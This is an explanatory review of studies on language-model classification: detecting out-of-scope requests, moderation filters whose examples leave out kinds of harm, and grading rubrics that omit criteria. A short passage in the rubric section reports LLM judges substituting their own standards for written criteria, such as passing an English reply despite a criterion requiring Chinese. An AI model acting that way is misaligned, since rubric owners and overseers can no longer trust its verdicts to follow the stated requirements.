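Arora and colleagues tested seven models from the Claude and Mistral families on six sets of real customer requests. Their prompts described each intent and included the most similar examples. Average recall on out-of-scope requests ranged from 0.25 for Claude v1 Instant to 0.64 for Mistral Large. Recall also varied widely between datasets. Claude v3 Haiku found 96% of the out-of-scope requests in one collection of shopping questions and 4% in another.

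To find out why, Arora and colleagues wrote requests for 20 narrow intents about buying laptops, such as asking for models under a certain price or with good reviews. They merged up to five of these into one broader intent and offered the model one to five intents at a time. The model got worse at detecting out-of-scope requests as the intents became broader and as their number grew. Breadth hardly affected its accuracy on requests that did fit one of the intents.

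Some of these errors are reasonable. If one label covers requests for laptops by price, reviews and delivery date, a request for laptops with a good warranty seems to belong there too, and a human clerk might well file it there. The model can't tell that whoever defined the label meant it to cover only those three criteria. A broad label helps the model group varied requests within a category, but it can also lead the model to include requests from outside it.

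### Newer models

The problem has persisted in later tests, though most of them used small or open models. In *Ellipsoid-Based Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Classification* (2025), Zou, Zhang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B a list of 19 of the BANKING77 intents and a special label for everything else. It scored 24% overall, or 30% with five random examples. About three quarters of the test requests fit none of the listed intents, so the model could have caught at most 31% of those without examples and 39% with them, even if it got every other request wrong.

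Zou and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 on the known intents, took its internal state after each request, and trained a boundary around the states belonging to each intent. They treated any request whose state fell outside every boundary as unknown. This method scored 84%, while the same fine-tuned model scored 26% when it wrote the answer itself. The model's internal states evidently contained much of the information needed to reject a request, but its written answers reflected little of it.

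*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports a test with scanned documents instead of requests. The prompts listed sixteen document types, such as letter and invoice, and a "none of the above" option, but gave no examples. None of the 2,909 documents belonged to any of the types. Llama 4 Maverick chose "none of the above" for 3% to 8% of them, depending on the wording of the prompt, while Qwen 3 32B did so for 51% to 64%. Incomplete examples can't explain the errors, because the prompts had no examples. A model may be more likely to choose a specific label than "none of the above".

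The wording of the definitions had an effect similar to the one Arora and colleagues found. One prompt defined the document types by the dataset's own broad conventions, under which a check stub can be a "budget" and a press release a "presentation", and another used ordinary definitions. All four models rejected more documents with the ordinary definitions. But the experiment did not measure how often the models rejected documents that did belong, so the ordinary definitions may only have made them reject more documents of every kind.

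How closely the wrong options resemble the right one also matters a great deal. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) covers models that choose from lists of options, including lists where "none of the above" was the only correct choice. The models selected it 93% to 100% of the time when the other options came at random from elsewhere in the dataset, but only 7% to 37% of the time in lists from a dataset of European Court of Human Rights cases. With a shop's prompt, a model might therefore recognize that a request for a poem fits none of the intents, but still misclassify a request that resembles a billing question.

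Some small models rarely choose "None of the Above". In one question set in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B chose it on only 3.2% of the questions where it was the correct answer. The model usually chose a well-known name instead.

There is less evidence on the strongest models. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares classifiers that sort reports of security incidents into a list of known risks. About 38% of the reports in its test set fit none of the risks, and a frontier model correctly identified 49% of those. That is close to GPT-4's result on banking requests, but the tasks are too different to compare the results meaningfully.

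### What an "other" label recovers

The same analysis of security incidents also shows what happens without an "other" label. One classifier assigned a specific risk to every report, so it found none of the out-of-scope ones. Correcting the totals afterwards could not recover them, because the correction scales up the number of times a classifier predicts a category, and this classifier never predicted "out of scope". Even a label that catches only 40% of out-of-scope reports is a large improvement.

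A model that catches more out-of-scope requests can also raise more false alarms by rejecting requests that do fit an intent. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on 6,492 real requests to a deployed system with 42 intents. A small classifier narrowed the choice to three intents, and Llama 3.1 8B read descriptions of those three and either picked one or rejected the request. Llama found 40% of the out-of-scope requests with a precision of 51%. After fine-tuning, it found 70% with almost the same precision. For every 100 out-of-scope requests, the fine-tuned model caught about 30 more and raised about 30 more false alarms.

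Other methods improve recall on out-of-scope requests but make more errors on known ones. Arora and colleagues had Mistral 7B choose an intent, then compared its internal state for the request with its states for that intent's examples, and rejected the request if they differed too much. On questions to an online gaming company, recall on out-of-scope requests rose from 21% to 95%, but accuracy on the known intents fell from 69% to 41%. Such a system would turn away many customers it could have served.

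False alarms also weigh more heavily in a real inbox than in most experiments, because precision depends on how common out-of-scope requests are:

```
precision =            share × recall
            ─────────────────────────────────────────────
            share × recall + (1 − share) × false-alarm rate
```

When Grote and colleagues made 20% of the intents unknown, they kept all the requests with those intents for the test but only 40% of the others, so unknown requests made up about 38% of the test. Suppose a model rejects 42% of unknown requests and wrongly rejects 5% of known ones. On that test, its precision, the fraction of rejected requests that are in fact unknown, is 84%. In an inbox where 3% of requests are unknown, its precision is 21%. Out of 1,000 requests, it would reject about 13 correctly and 49 by mistake.

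The same model can be acceptable if the shop sends the 62 messages to a person, which takes little effort, but useless if the shop tells 49 customers that it can't help them.

Checking the answer against the list of labels takes almost no effort and catches a few more of these requests. Models sometimes make up a label instead of choosing "other". When a user asked how many prime numbers there are below 100, ChatGPT answered with the intent "math", which was not on the list. Wang and colleagues saw this on about 8.5% of the requests in one test and counted it as a failure. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* treats made-up labels such as "legal document" as rejections, since they mean in effect that no listed type applied. A program can send all such answers to a person.

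### Defining "other" and giving examples of it

A clear definition of the catch-all category helps too. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B sort news reports of political violence in Pakistan into twelve types, one of them "Other". The instructions defined "Other" mainly as whatever did not fit elsewhere. The model found 42% of the reports that belonged there, and its F1 of 0.40 implies that about 39% of the reports it labeled "Other" were labeled correctly. It mislabeled almost a third of the true "Other" reports as "Assassination".

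Tai and Li rewrote the definition of "Other" to give two positive conditions: the report contains too little information about who attacked whom, or the event fits no other type. They also narrowed "Assassination" to cases where the killer deliberately targeted the victim, since the old definition covered any body found with bullet wounds. On new reports, the F1 for "Other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54. So an "other" label can fail because a neighboring category is too broad, in which case that category's definition needs fixing.

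A fallback label can also catch items that belong under other labels. In Tai and Li's second case, which covered statements about European summits, the model labeled 70 statements with the fallback "Descriptive", and 29 of them belonged elsewhere. The instructions contradicted each other about statements on the future. Resolving the contradiction improved results for the other labels but slightly lowered the F1 of "Descriptive".

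Adding examples of "other" to the prompt carries a risk, because the label has no typical member. Five examples show five particular topics, and the model may apply the label only to requests like those. Grote and colleagues raise this risk before reporting their results, and their results for the direct question are consistent with it. With five examples of outliers, the model flagged fewer requests and was right more often about those it flagged, as it would be if it were using a narrower category. The examples may also have set a high standard for how different an outlier must be. One of the paper's illustrations marks "The cake is delicious" as an outlier among sentences about weather and politics, and a slightly unusual banking question would seem normal by comparison. Wang and colleagues also doubt that anyone could collect a comprehensive enough set of such examples.

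Developers can teach a model to reject requests without collecting unusual topics. For fine-tuning, Zaera and colleagues used each known request twice. One copy came with three candidate intents from the small classifier and its true intent as the answer. The other came with three wrong intents and the answer "out of scope". Because each request appeared with both kinds of answer, the model could not decide when to reject from the topic alone and had to compare the request with the intents offered. Arora and colleagues did something similar for a small conventional classifier by damaging known requests, for example by cutting "looking for a gaming laptop" to "looking for a", and labeling the results out of scope. Average recall on out-of-scope requests rose from 0.38 to 0.49.

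Both methods suggest that the shop's example of "none of these" should resemble its ordinary mail, though both involve training and neither shows that near misses would work as examples in a prompt. "Could your couriers deliver for my shop too?" is probably a better choice than a request for a cake recipe, because it shows that a message can mention delivery and still not belong under that label. Grote and colleagues chose their unknown examples at random and name selection by similarity as a next step.

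## Harmful posts of a kind the examples do not show

A message can belong under a label shown in the prompt but resemble none of that label's examples, as with the deletion requests that the shop's staff filed under "login". This happens often in moderation, because "harmful" covers spam, threats, slurs, scams and much else, and people keep coming up with new kinds of harmful posts.

### Withholding toxic comments

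Zhang, Zhang and Mi (2025), in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, tested this with the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. They wanted a filter that users could adjust through the prompt, and in one experiment they simulated a user who encounters a new kind of harm. The filter sorted texts into "harmful" and "benign". Its base examples came from a public collection of spam and ordinary text messages and another of sentences from film reviews, where negative sentences counted as harmful and positive ones as benign. They put between 0 and 128 of these base examples in the prompt, along with 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 toxic comments labeled "harmful", and measured the share of toxic comments in the test set that the model blocked.

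The prompts without any toxic comments test whether the model can block a kind of harmful post that its examples do not show. Given enough base examples, the model blocked over 98% of the toxic comments, missing fewer than ten of the 500 in the test set. In Liu's four-way test, every model lost at least 34 points when the examples left out the label "dog". The models and prompts differ too much for a close comparison, but leaving out one kind of post within a label seems to do far less damage than leaving out a whole label.

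When there were few base examples, adding one or two toxic comments sharply improved the blocking rate, and adding four or eight improved it little further. When there were many, the rate was already so high that toxic examples could barely improve it, although it fluctuated more without them. Adding a definition of toxicity to the instructions also helped when base examples were scarce, but made little difference with 16 or more. Neither addition hurt the detection of spam and negative reviews, at least with 32 or more base examples.

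The gain from adding one or two toxic comments as examples may come partly from their labels. Each was labeled "harmful", and in a prompt with only four base examples, two more such labels noticeably raise the share of harmful examples. Adding two spam messages instead would have shown how much of the gain comes from that higher share alone.

The 98% is a recall figure, and a filter that blocks everything has perfect recall. This filter didn't block everything, since it still sorted text messages and reviews well. But Zhang and colleagues had removed both the toxic and the non-toxic comments from the examples, and they don't report how many non-toxic comments the filter blocked. In an earlier test, with all three kinds of harm in the examples, the model flagged benign texts substantially more often than it did with a separate prompt for each kind. Zhang and colleagues suggest that mixed examples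 teach a broader notion of harm, and a notion that includes gloomy sentences about films would surely include insults too.

Toxic comments are also fairly similar to what the examples showed. When Zhang and colleagues later labeled posts from the social network Mastodon, about three quarters of the toxic ones also got the label "negative", and only six got no other label. Leaving spam out of the examples would have been a harder test, because an advertisement can have a cheerful tone.

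### What the word "harmful" contributes

Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to cues that different kinds of harm share. This explanation fits the task-recognition view, in which the model has already learned during training what "harmful" means. There is some good evidence for that view in this case.

Part of that evidence comes from a user who wants the opposite, to let toxic comments through. Zhang and colleagues added toxic comments labeled "benign" to the same base examples, none of which was a toxic comment. One or two were enough when there were few base examples, but the effect weakened as the number of base examples grew. More spam and bad reviews labeled "harmful" made the model more likely to block toxic comments, so it was generalizing to a kind of post that the base examples didn't include.

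The generalization is a nuisance for this user because, if the examples leave out an exemption, the model will block the exempted posts by default. Four or more relabeled comments largely solved the problem. A written statement that toxic texts count as benign worked better than a single relabeled comment. When given both the statement and eight relabeled comments, the model let through about 99% of toxic posts, even with 128 base examples.

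Krishna Kumar tested the same model on hate speech and found that the examples hardly mattered. Accuracy was 66.4% with no examples and 66.8% with eight, and about 85% of the answers were the same. Flipping the labels on the eight examples lowered accuracy only to 53.7%, while on film reviews flipping the labels lowered it by more than 40 points. When examples change so few answers, it can't matter much which kinds they leave out, and better examples wouldn't have improved accuracy much either.

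Labels without a prior meaning don't give the model this help. Gao and Gao switched off a large group of the model's feed-forward components, which process each position of the text separately. This weakened the correct label more than three times as much when the labels were natural words as when they were arbitrary symbols. The model evidently relies on these components much more for natural labels than for symbols. In Liu's experiments, the model could learn what the nonsense labels meant only from the examples.

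A direct test, which Zhang and colleagues did not try, would repeat the toxicity experiment with "foo" and "bar" in place of "harmful" and "benign". The model would then have to work out what spam and bad reviews have in common, and "things people would rather not read" is only one possible answer.

### Examples unlike the query

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, studied more generally what happens when no example resembles the new input. They sorted prompts by whether the prompt contains an example similar to the new input and whether the model recognizes the task. They tested eight models with 1.6 to 40 billion parameters.

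To judge recognition, they applied the logit lens to the labels in the examples and recorded the highest rank that a word naming the task reached in any layer. In a prompt that paired countries with their capitals, the word "capital" ranked first. When they replaced the capitals with "foo" and "bar", its score dropped to zero.

Models did well without similar examples when they recognized the task. On film reviews, capitals and the colors of objects, one dissimilar example worked much better than an instruction alone, and further examples added little. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models were answering mostly from what they had learned in training. Dissimilar examples were nearly useless for tasks the models did not recognize. On a set of messages sorted by emotion, almost all the models tended to repeat the label of the first example, whatever the message expressed.

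Toxic comments in a prompt about harm probably fall in the first group. But a label's meaning isn't always enough on its own. The emotion task's labels were ordinary words such as "happy" and "angry", and the models still didn't recognize the task. Those prompts used neutral formatting and didn't describe the task. When Zhao and colleagues added a description to a similar task, sorting questions by type, recognition and accuracy both improved. Zhang and colleagues' prompts always stated that the task was to detect harmful text, which may be one reason their incomplete examples did so little damage.

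### Harms that training also left out

A model can fall back on its training only for kinds of harm that appeared in its training data. Toxicity is one of the most familiar kinds, and the comments in the test came from a public competition dataset that researchers have used for years. Other tests therefore withhold kinds of harm from the training data, which differs from withholding them from a prompt.

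*RSafe* (2025) reports that ShieldGemma-9B, a moderation model trained on four kinds of harm (dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material), failed to flag a harmful text outside those four. By contrast, *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Roblox Guard 1.0, which reads its list of harm categories from the prompt, stayed accurate on datasets with categories that its training had not explicitly included. *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025) has separate tests for hate against groups missing from the training data and for familiar groups attacked in unfamiliar terms, which show whether a model handles one well and the other badly.

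A high blocking rate also doesn't show that a model can identify the kind of harm in a post. *Shieldstral* (2026) tests this by asking about one category at a time and showing the model two harmful texts, one from that category and one from a closely related category. A model that only detects harm in general will answer yes to both. Zhang and colleagues' test can't reveal this weakness because all their harmful texts shared one label. The weakness hardly matters for a platform that bans everything on the list, but one that permits swearing and bans threats needs a model that can tell them apart.

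Some rules can't be part of a word's general meaning. In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied posts on the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu that set men and women against each other. They sorted 50,000 posts into four levels of risk, and when the policy changed, 10,000 of them got a different level. Training may well teach a model to recognize hostility between the sexes, but it can't teach the model a policy that the platform changed last month.

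### From benchmarks to Mastodon posts

Zhang and colleagues also ran their filter on 3,000 posts from Mastodon, this time with 48 public examples that covered toxicity, spam and negative sentiment. F1 was 0.795, down from 0.887 on the benchmark texts. They suspected the examples were too unlike Mastodon posts, so they replaced them with labeled Mastodon posts, and then added a short reason for each label. In a separate test, the model had to name the kind of harm.

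| Examples in the prompt | Precision | Recall | Benign posts flagged | F1 | F1 for spam, when naming the kind | F1 for toxic, when naming the kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| public collections | 72.4% | 88.3% | 20.3% | 0.795 | 0.301 | 0.509 |
| Mastodon posts | 71.4% | 83.6% | 22.4% | 0.770 | 0.777 | 0.449 |
| Mastodon posts with reasons | 96.6% | 80.0% | 1.9% | 0.875 | 0.834 | 0.563 |

F1 fell further with Mastodon examples, though it should have partly recovered if missing kinds of post had caused the drop. With the public examples, the filter missed about 140 harmful posts and wrongly flagged more than 350 benign ones. Adding reasons to the Mastodon examples then removed nearly all the false alarms, while recall fell slightly. Zhang and colleagues blame noise, meaning that many Mastodon posts are so ambiguous that a label alone teaches the model little. On these figures, missing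 kinds of harm explain very little of the drop. The effect of the reasons alone is less clear, since Zhang and colleagues never added them to the public examples.

For spam, by contrast, replacing the public examples with Mastodon posts raised F1 from 0.301 to 0.777 before any reasons were added. The public examples of spam were text messages from a collection released in 2012, while spam on Mastodon tends to consist of many links and hashtags. The public examples therefore included the "spam" label but not this kind of spam, which the Mastodon posts supplied. Spam accounted for only 188 of the 3,000 posts, so the overall F1 barely reflects the improvement.

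The way Zhang and colleagues chose their test posts also hides harmful posts that the filter missed. They first ran the filter, with 48 public examples, on 15,000 posts. It flagged 2,384 and passed 12,616. They then kept 1,500 posts from each group, which was 63% of the flagged posts and 12% of the passed ones. The harmful posts that the filter missed were among those it passed, so most of them were left out of the test.

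Assuming the filter flagged much the same posts in the test as it had in the selection, we can roughly correct the results by weighting each group back to its original size. This lowers recall with the public examples from 88% to about 60%, and missed posts then outnumber false alarms by about two to one. We therefore can't conclude that noise is the main explanation just because most errors in the table are false alarms. The missed posts could be unfamiliar kinds of harm or borderline complaints that annotators happened to call negative, and the published figures don't separate the two.

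### Examples picked to match each post

A prompt can use different examples for each post. In *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms*, Bonagiri, Li and colleagues (2025) had a program choose a set of examples for each YouTube video that together covered as many aspects of the video's title as possible. For a title about winning money at a casino, it might choose one example about gambling and another about get-rich-quick schemes. The videos came from a collection with six kinds of harm, including misinformation, clickbait and physical danger, and the model had to label each video harmful or harmless.

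With titles alone, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from about 69% without examples to 78% with eight, and further examples made almost no difference. With titles and thumbnails, it rose from 70% to 79%. "Coverage" here means how well the examples cover the title being judged, so a prompt might show only one or two of the six kinds of harm. Bonagiri and colleagues never withheld a kind of harm from the pool of examples, and their accuracy figures combine all six. The nine-point gain therefore shows that relevant examples help, but not how accurately the model judges a video whose kind of harm is missing from the pool.

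The size of the gain also varies a lot. On a set of hate speech posts, GPT-4o-mini rose from 77% to 94%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo was already at about 92% without examples and stayed there. For a set of toxic comments, the paper's results for GPT-4o-mini conflict. One table shows accuracy falling from about 75% to 73% with eight examples, and another shows it rising from 71% to 89%.

Lu and colleagues' system finds the 16 most similar posts in a library of 40,000 past decisions and counts each one's label as a vote if the similarity passes a threshold set for that case. If none passes, the post goes to a human reviewer. Zhang and colleagues' filter would have guessed a label, and for toxic comments it would usually have been right. Sending the post to a person makes more sense when the rules are peculiar to the platform, because what the model has learned about harm in general is a poor guide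 to those rules.

### Definitions as a remedy

Writing a definition is less work than collecting examples, and a definition can cover kinds of harm that nobody has an example of yet. In both moderation studies, though, definitions added little once the prompt had enough examples. Bonagiri and colleagues described all six kinds of harm in the instructions, with typical cases of each, and accuracy rose by at most 0.37 points. In Zhang and colleagues' toxicity experiment, the definition stopped mattering at about 16 base examples. Definitions did more to reduce false alarms. With all three kinds of harm in the examples, defining "harmful" and "benign" raised the filter's best F1 from 0.918 to 0.934, mainly because the model flagged fewer benign texts.

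Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, tested definitions in prompts without examples. They broke 20 existing definitions of hate speech into 14 elements, such as the target of the attack or the statement that hate can be implicit, and recombined these into new definitions. The effect depended on the model. Flan-T5 XL did better with every definition than without one. Llama 3 8B did best with no definition on two of three datasets. On one of these, its macro-F1 was 84.8 without a definition and at most 80.1 with one. Llama 3 8B had perhaps already learned a usable concept of hate speech, which a definition could only distort. A definition would probably help more with a vaguer word such as "harmful".

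Describing a particular kind of post did reduce errors on that kind. When Melis and colleagues told Mistral 7B that hate speech can be implicit, coded or ironic, its error rate on one group of harder cases fell from 18.8% to 15.7%. When they told it that attacks on someone's opinions or personality are offensive but not hate speech, its error rate on harmless posts that look hateful fell from 34.8% to 23.3%. But the same sentence raised the error rate on hate speech in disguised spelling from 20.8% to 29.2%. A sentence meant for one kind of post can change how strictly the model treats others, so anyone who adds one should measure the error rates on the other kinds again.

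A prompt's examples can easily leave out kinds of benign posts too. Llama 3 8B wrongly flagged about 94% of the posts that quoted hate speech in order to condemn it. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) found that rules for such exceptions matter for current models as well. On random posts from the social network Bluesky, models given only the names and short descriptions of the banned categories flagged far more posts than human annotators did. Adding detailed rules on what each category covers and exempts roughly halved the number of posts flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.60 with the full written policy and 0.59 with the best selection of past decisions as examples. Only 27 of the 1,000 random posts were harmful, so this difference is too small to show that either method is better.

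## Grading rubrics and category lists that leave something out

A written list can have gaps just as a set of examples can, and grading shows clearly what those gaps do. Many companies now have a language model grade answers that have no single correct version, such as legal memos or medical advice. The grading model, or judge, works from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) describe a typical set-up. Each criterion is a yes-or-no requirement with a weight of 5 (critical), 3 (major) or 1 (minor). The judge decides which criteria the answer meets, and a program computes the score:

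```
score =  total weight of the criteria that the answer meets
         ──────────────────────────────────────────────────
                 total weight of all the criteria
```

### An answer that meets every criterion

Suppose a patient writes, "I take warfarin to prevent blood clots. What can I take for my sore knee?" Ibuprofen is a poor choice because taking it with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding. The rubric for grading answers has criteria for accuracy and tone but none for drug interactions. One answer recommends ibuprofen in a friendly tone, while another curtly recommends paracetamol and warns against ibuprofen.

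| Criterion | Weight | Friendly answer, ibuprofen | Curt answer, paracetamol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct dose of any drug it recommends | 5 | met | met |
| Correctly describes common causes of knee pain | 3 | met | met |
| Has a friendly tone | 1 | met | not met |
| **Score** | | **100%** | **89%** |
| Added: warns against ibuprofen with warfarin | 5 | not met | met |
| **Score with the added criterion** | | **64%** | **93%** |

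Without the added criterion, the dangerous answer gets the higher grade because of its tone. The prompt for the shop's inbox had a similar gap because it didn't tell the model to flag deletion requests.

A gap in a rubric can do more harm than a gap in the examples. Zhang and colleagues' filter blocked nearly all toxic comments, even though its prompt included no examples of them, because it could use what it had learned about harm in training. A judge probably also knows the danger of combining warfarin and ibuprofen, but the scoring formula doesn't count a flaw that no criterion mentions. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) likewise points out that, in grading code, a violation of an omitted requirement isn't counted even if the judge assesses every written criterion correctly.

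A broader criterion, such as "the advice is medically accurate", might let the judge use its knowledge. But Tkachenko and colleagues show the judge only the answer and a single criterion, without the original question. If the answer doesn't mention warfarin, the judge has no information that the patient takes it, so the criterion has to include that fact.

### How often rubrics miss something

In *RIFT*, Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026) sort the faults they found in real rubrics into eight kinds, one of which is "missing criteria". A rubric has this fault if the task implies a checkable requirement that a good answer must meet and no criterion lets a grader evaluate it. To identify this fault, an annotator lists the task's core requirements and looks for a criterion that covers each one. In one illustration, the task is to write a 200-word email with a subject line, and the rubric covers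 only tone, grammar and spelling. Describing a requirement too vaguely to grade counts as a different fault.

Annotators found missing criteria in 47% of the rubrics written by people and 37% of those generated by models. These percentages could come from samples as small as 19 and 30 rubrics, so the difference could easily be chance. Pairs of annotators agreed on whether criteria were missing about 87% of the time, but they could only notice requirements they thought of themselves. For example, an annotator who doesn't know that warfarin and ibuprofen interact would judge the rubric above complete.

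Automatic checks did worse. GPT-5.2, with the definitions in its prompt, reached an F1 of 0.69 at spotting missing criteria. Three other methods, which looked for rubrics on which judges disagreed or scores varied, reached 0.57 to 0.59. Flagging every rubric would score about 0.57 if four in ten had the fault, so these three methods were probably useless here. That makes sense, because judges who share an incomplete rubric can agree perfectly.

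In a later version of the study, Qi and colleagues deleted criteria from sound rubrics. The content-validity scores stayed high, presumably because they measure only the criteria that remain.

The study does not measure how much missing criteria change grades. Its closest measure counts all eight kinds of fault together. Rubrics had an average of 3.66 kinds of fault when a judge and a person preferred different answers, and 3.15 when they preferred the same one. The correlation was weak (0.16), and missing criteria may account for all, some or none of it.

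### Whether the judge fills the gap

A judge might also mark an answer down for something that the rubric doesn't mention. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. The researchers collected 2,458 cases, each with a long research report or the full record of a coding agent's work, one criterion, and a human verdict on whether the work met it. The best judges were about as accurate as the human annotators. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 94.7% on research reports and GPT-5.4 scored 89.4% on coding, with met and unmet criteria weighted equally.

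Peng and colleagues read through the judges' errors and found two main patterns. Some judges accepted partial evidence. One criterion required a table row to include a study's title, a statistical test and a measure of industry diversification, and Qwen3.5-27B passed a row that lacked these but had other details about the study. Other judges added requirements that weren't in the criterion. Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that described a filter for copied code because the answer never explicitly called the filter a necessary safeguard. The paper doesn't report how common each pattern was.

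In one error, DeepSeek V4 Pro, acting as the judge, replaced a written criterion with its own standard. The criterion required the coding agent to address the user in Chinese. The agent wrote in English, and the judge passed it because the user had also written in English. Matching the user's language is a sensible norm, but the judge had no instruction to apply it.

Judges can therefore bring in outside standards, but a rubric writer can't count on them to choose the right ones. The three leading judges' errors overlapped by an average of only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding. Under a broad accuracy criterion, one judge might fail the ibuprofen answer and another might pass it because the dose is right. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because it asked judges only about written criteria.

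A rubric can also mention a requirement but leave out how much it matters. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer that reached the right conclusion without naming the decisive section of the law. The grading rules can be read in two ways on how many points to deduct for this omission. Three human examiners gave the answer 1, 7 and 8 points. Three language models all noticed the missing section number and gave it more than 1 point but fewer than 7. In this case, the examiners applied the ambiguous rules less consistently than the models did.

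### Finding the criteria and then losing them

One way to avoid gaps in a rubric is to have a model write far more criteria than needed and keep the best. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, applied this to legal reviews of companies and contracts. They developed the method on 16 tasks and tested it on four others, for which experts had written rubrics of 58 to 73 criteria. The model, GPT-5.6-sol, was given the task and its documents but not the experts' rubric.

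Four of the five generation processes searched for new criteria. One let the model propose criteria freely, in four separate runs. Another went through the contract provisions one by one, a third followed people and companies from document to document, and a fourth checked whether the analysis should reflect stated facts. The fifth process restored details such as amounts and dates to existing criteria. After removing duplicates, Karkehabadi and colleagues had between 336 and 478 candidate criteria per task.

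Coverage was measured as recall, the share of the experts' criteria for which at least one candidate stated the same requirement. For each expert criterion, a program found the six most similar candidates, and the model checked whether any matched. The full pool covered 87.6% of the experts' criteria.

Grading with 400 criteria is impractical, so the next step was to rank them. Each candidate's score was its average similarity in meaning to its five nearest neighbors in the pool, on the assumption that a requirement the model generates repeatedly is probably important. For comparison, a second procedure used the experts' rubric, repeatedly selecting the candidate that covered the most expert criteria not yet covered.

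| Criteria kept | Experts' criteria covered, ranking by similarity | Experts' criteria covered, selection using the experts' rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 45% |
| 30 | 24% | 82% |
| 60 | 35% | 88% |
| 100 | 53% | 88% |
| 200 | 72% | 88% |

A rubric of 60 criteria chosen by similarity ranking missed about 65% of the experts' criteria. The model had failed to generate about 12% of the experts' criteria. It had generated the other 52.7%, but the ranking placed them too low to be included. Karkehabadi and colleagues therefore blame the ranking, which caused about four fifths of the loss.

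The ranking method makes this result likely because it gives higher scores to criteria that resemble others. If the model writes "the advice is accurate" in twenty wordings, all twenty get high scores and fill the list with near-copies, while a warning about warfarin that appears only once gets a low score. Karkehabadi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest choosing criteria jointly, so that each one adds something new.

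The paper's baseline also suggests that selection can work better than this ranking did. When asked once for a rubric, the same model wrote one that covered about 78% of the experts' criteria, more than the top 200 from the ranked pool. The comparison is rough because the paper doesn't report how many criteria that rubric contained, but the model evidently chose a fairly good set while writing it. By contrast, asking a model to prune the finished pool lowered F1 by about ten points.

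Each new starting point for the search raised recall by 6 to 10 points, while generating more criteria from existing starting points added at most 1.5 points.

The exact size of the gap is uncertain. The estimate comes from four tasks, and the model that wrote the criteria also judged the matches, with no human check. The comparison procedure also had the answer key, which no real selector would have. And a useful criterion would count as a failure to match if the experts had forgotten to include it. Qi and colleagues found gaps in almost half of the human-written rubrics they examined.

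### Looking for bad answers that pass

Tkachenko and colleagues look for gaps in a draft rubric by testing what it lets through. Rubricon writes five drafts, keeps the one whose criteria best separate a strong model's answers from a weak model's, and revises it in five steps. To measure the result, they had eight models answer each task and calculated the correlation between the generated rubric's ranking of the answers and an expert rubric's ranking. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

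| Step | What it does | Correlation with experts' ranking | Average number of criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected draft | | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| Gap fill | takes useful criteria from the other four drafts | 0.362 | 23.9 |
| Prompt coverage | splits the task into explicit requirements and checks that each has a criterion | 0.362 | 24.6 |
| Negative probing | writes bad answers that the rubric may overlook, and adds criteria for their defects | 0.388 | 28.3 |
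| Completeness probing | writes an answer to satisfy every criterion, and adds criteria for what it still lacks | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| Pruning | removes criteria that favor weak answers or that an evasive answer could meet | 0.408 | 26.7 |

Negative probing produced more than half of the improvement. The prompt-coverage check, which closely resembles the annotators' procedure in the study by Qi and colleagues, produced none on average. The medical case suggests a reason, since the patient never asked about interactions and a list of the question's explicit requirements could easily omit them. In both probing steps, a reviewer model sees the question and an answer but not the rubric. Such a reviewer would very likely flag ibuprofen for someone on warfarin if one of the bad answers happened to recommend it. However, the steps build on each other, so a different order might have changed how much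 of the improvement each one produced.

A second round of revision raised the correlation to 0.428, which is still modest but 9% higher than the strongest rival method's 0.393. Tkachenko and colleagues measured how rubrics rank answers, so some of the gain may come from better wording or weights rather than fewer gaps.

The rubrics also worked better for training. Tkachenko and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on health questions, using the generated rubrics to reward its answers, and then used criteria written by physicians to grade it on new questions. It scored 4.5% higher than the same model trained with the rival method's rubrics.

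### Listing everything

The obvious remedy for omissions is a list that names everything. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried a version of this with image descriptions in *CaptionQA*. They had 24 models describe 657 images, and a separate text model then answered multiple-choice questions about each image from the description alone. One prompt asked for a very long and detailed description. Another listed the kinds of information to cover, such as color, material or the position of objects, and told the model to skip any that didn't apply.

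The list lowered accuracy in 23 of 25 categories, by 10.8 points on average. The largest drop, 33 points, was on specialized document content such as the key figures in financial reports. This is surprising because Yang and colleagues had generated the questions from the same categories, so the models had a list of what the test would cover. The descriptions were also longer with the list, averaging 650 words instead of 510.

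Yang and colleagues conclude that the models imitated the format of the list. In their example, GPT-5 filled in the headings as if completing a form and gave less information than it did when asked for a long description. They also suggest that a heading may lead a model to invent details when it can't see the answer.

Their figures support the first explanation better than the second. The models mostly left things out, even with a reminder. An invented detail should usually lead to a wrong answer, but the share of questions that the text model declined to answer because the description lacked the information rose by 8.8 points, leaving only about two points of the drop for additional wrong answers. On ordinary photographs, GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 4% to 2% with the list.

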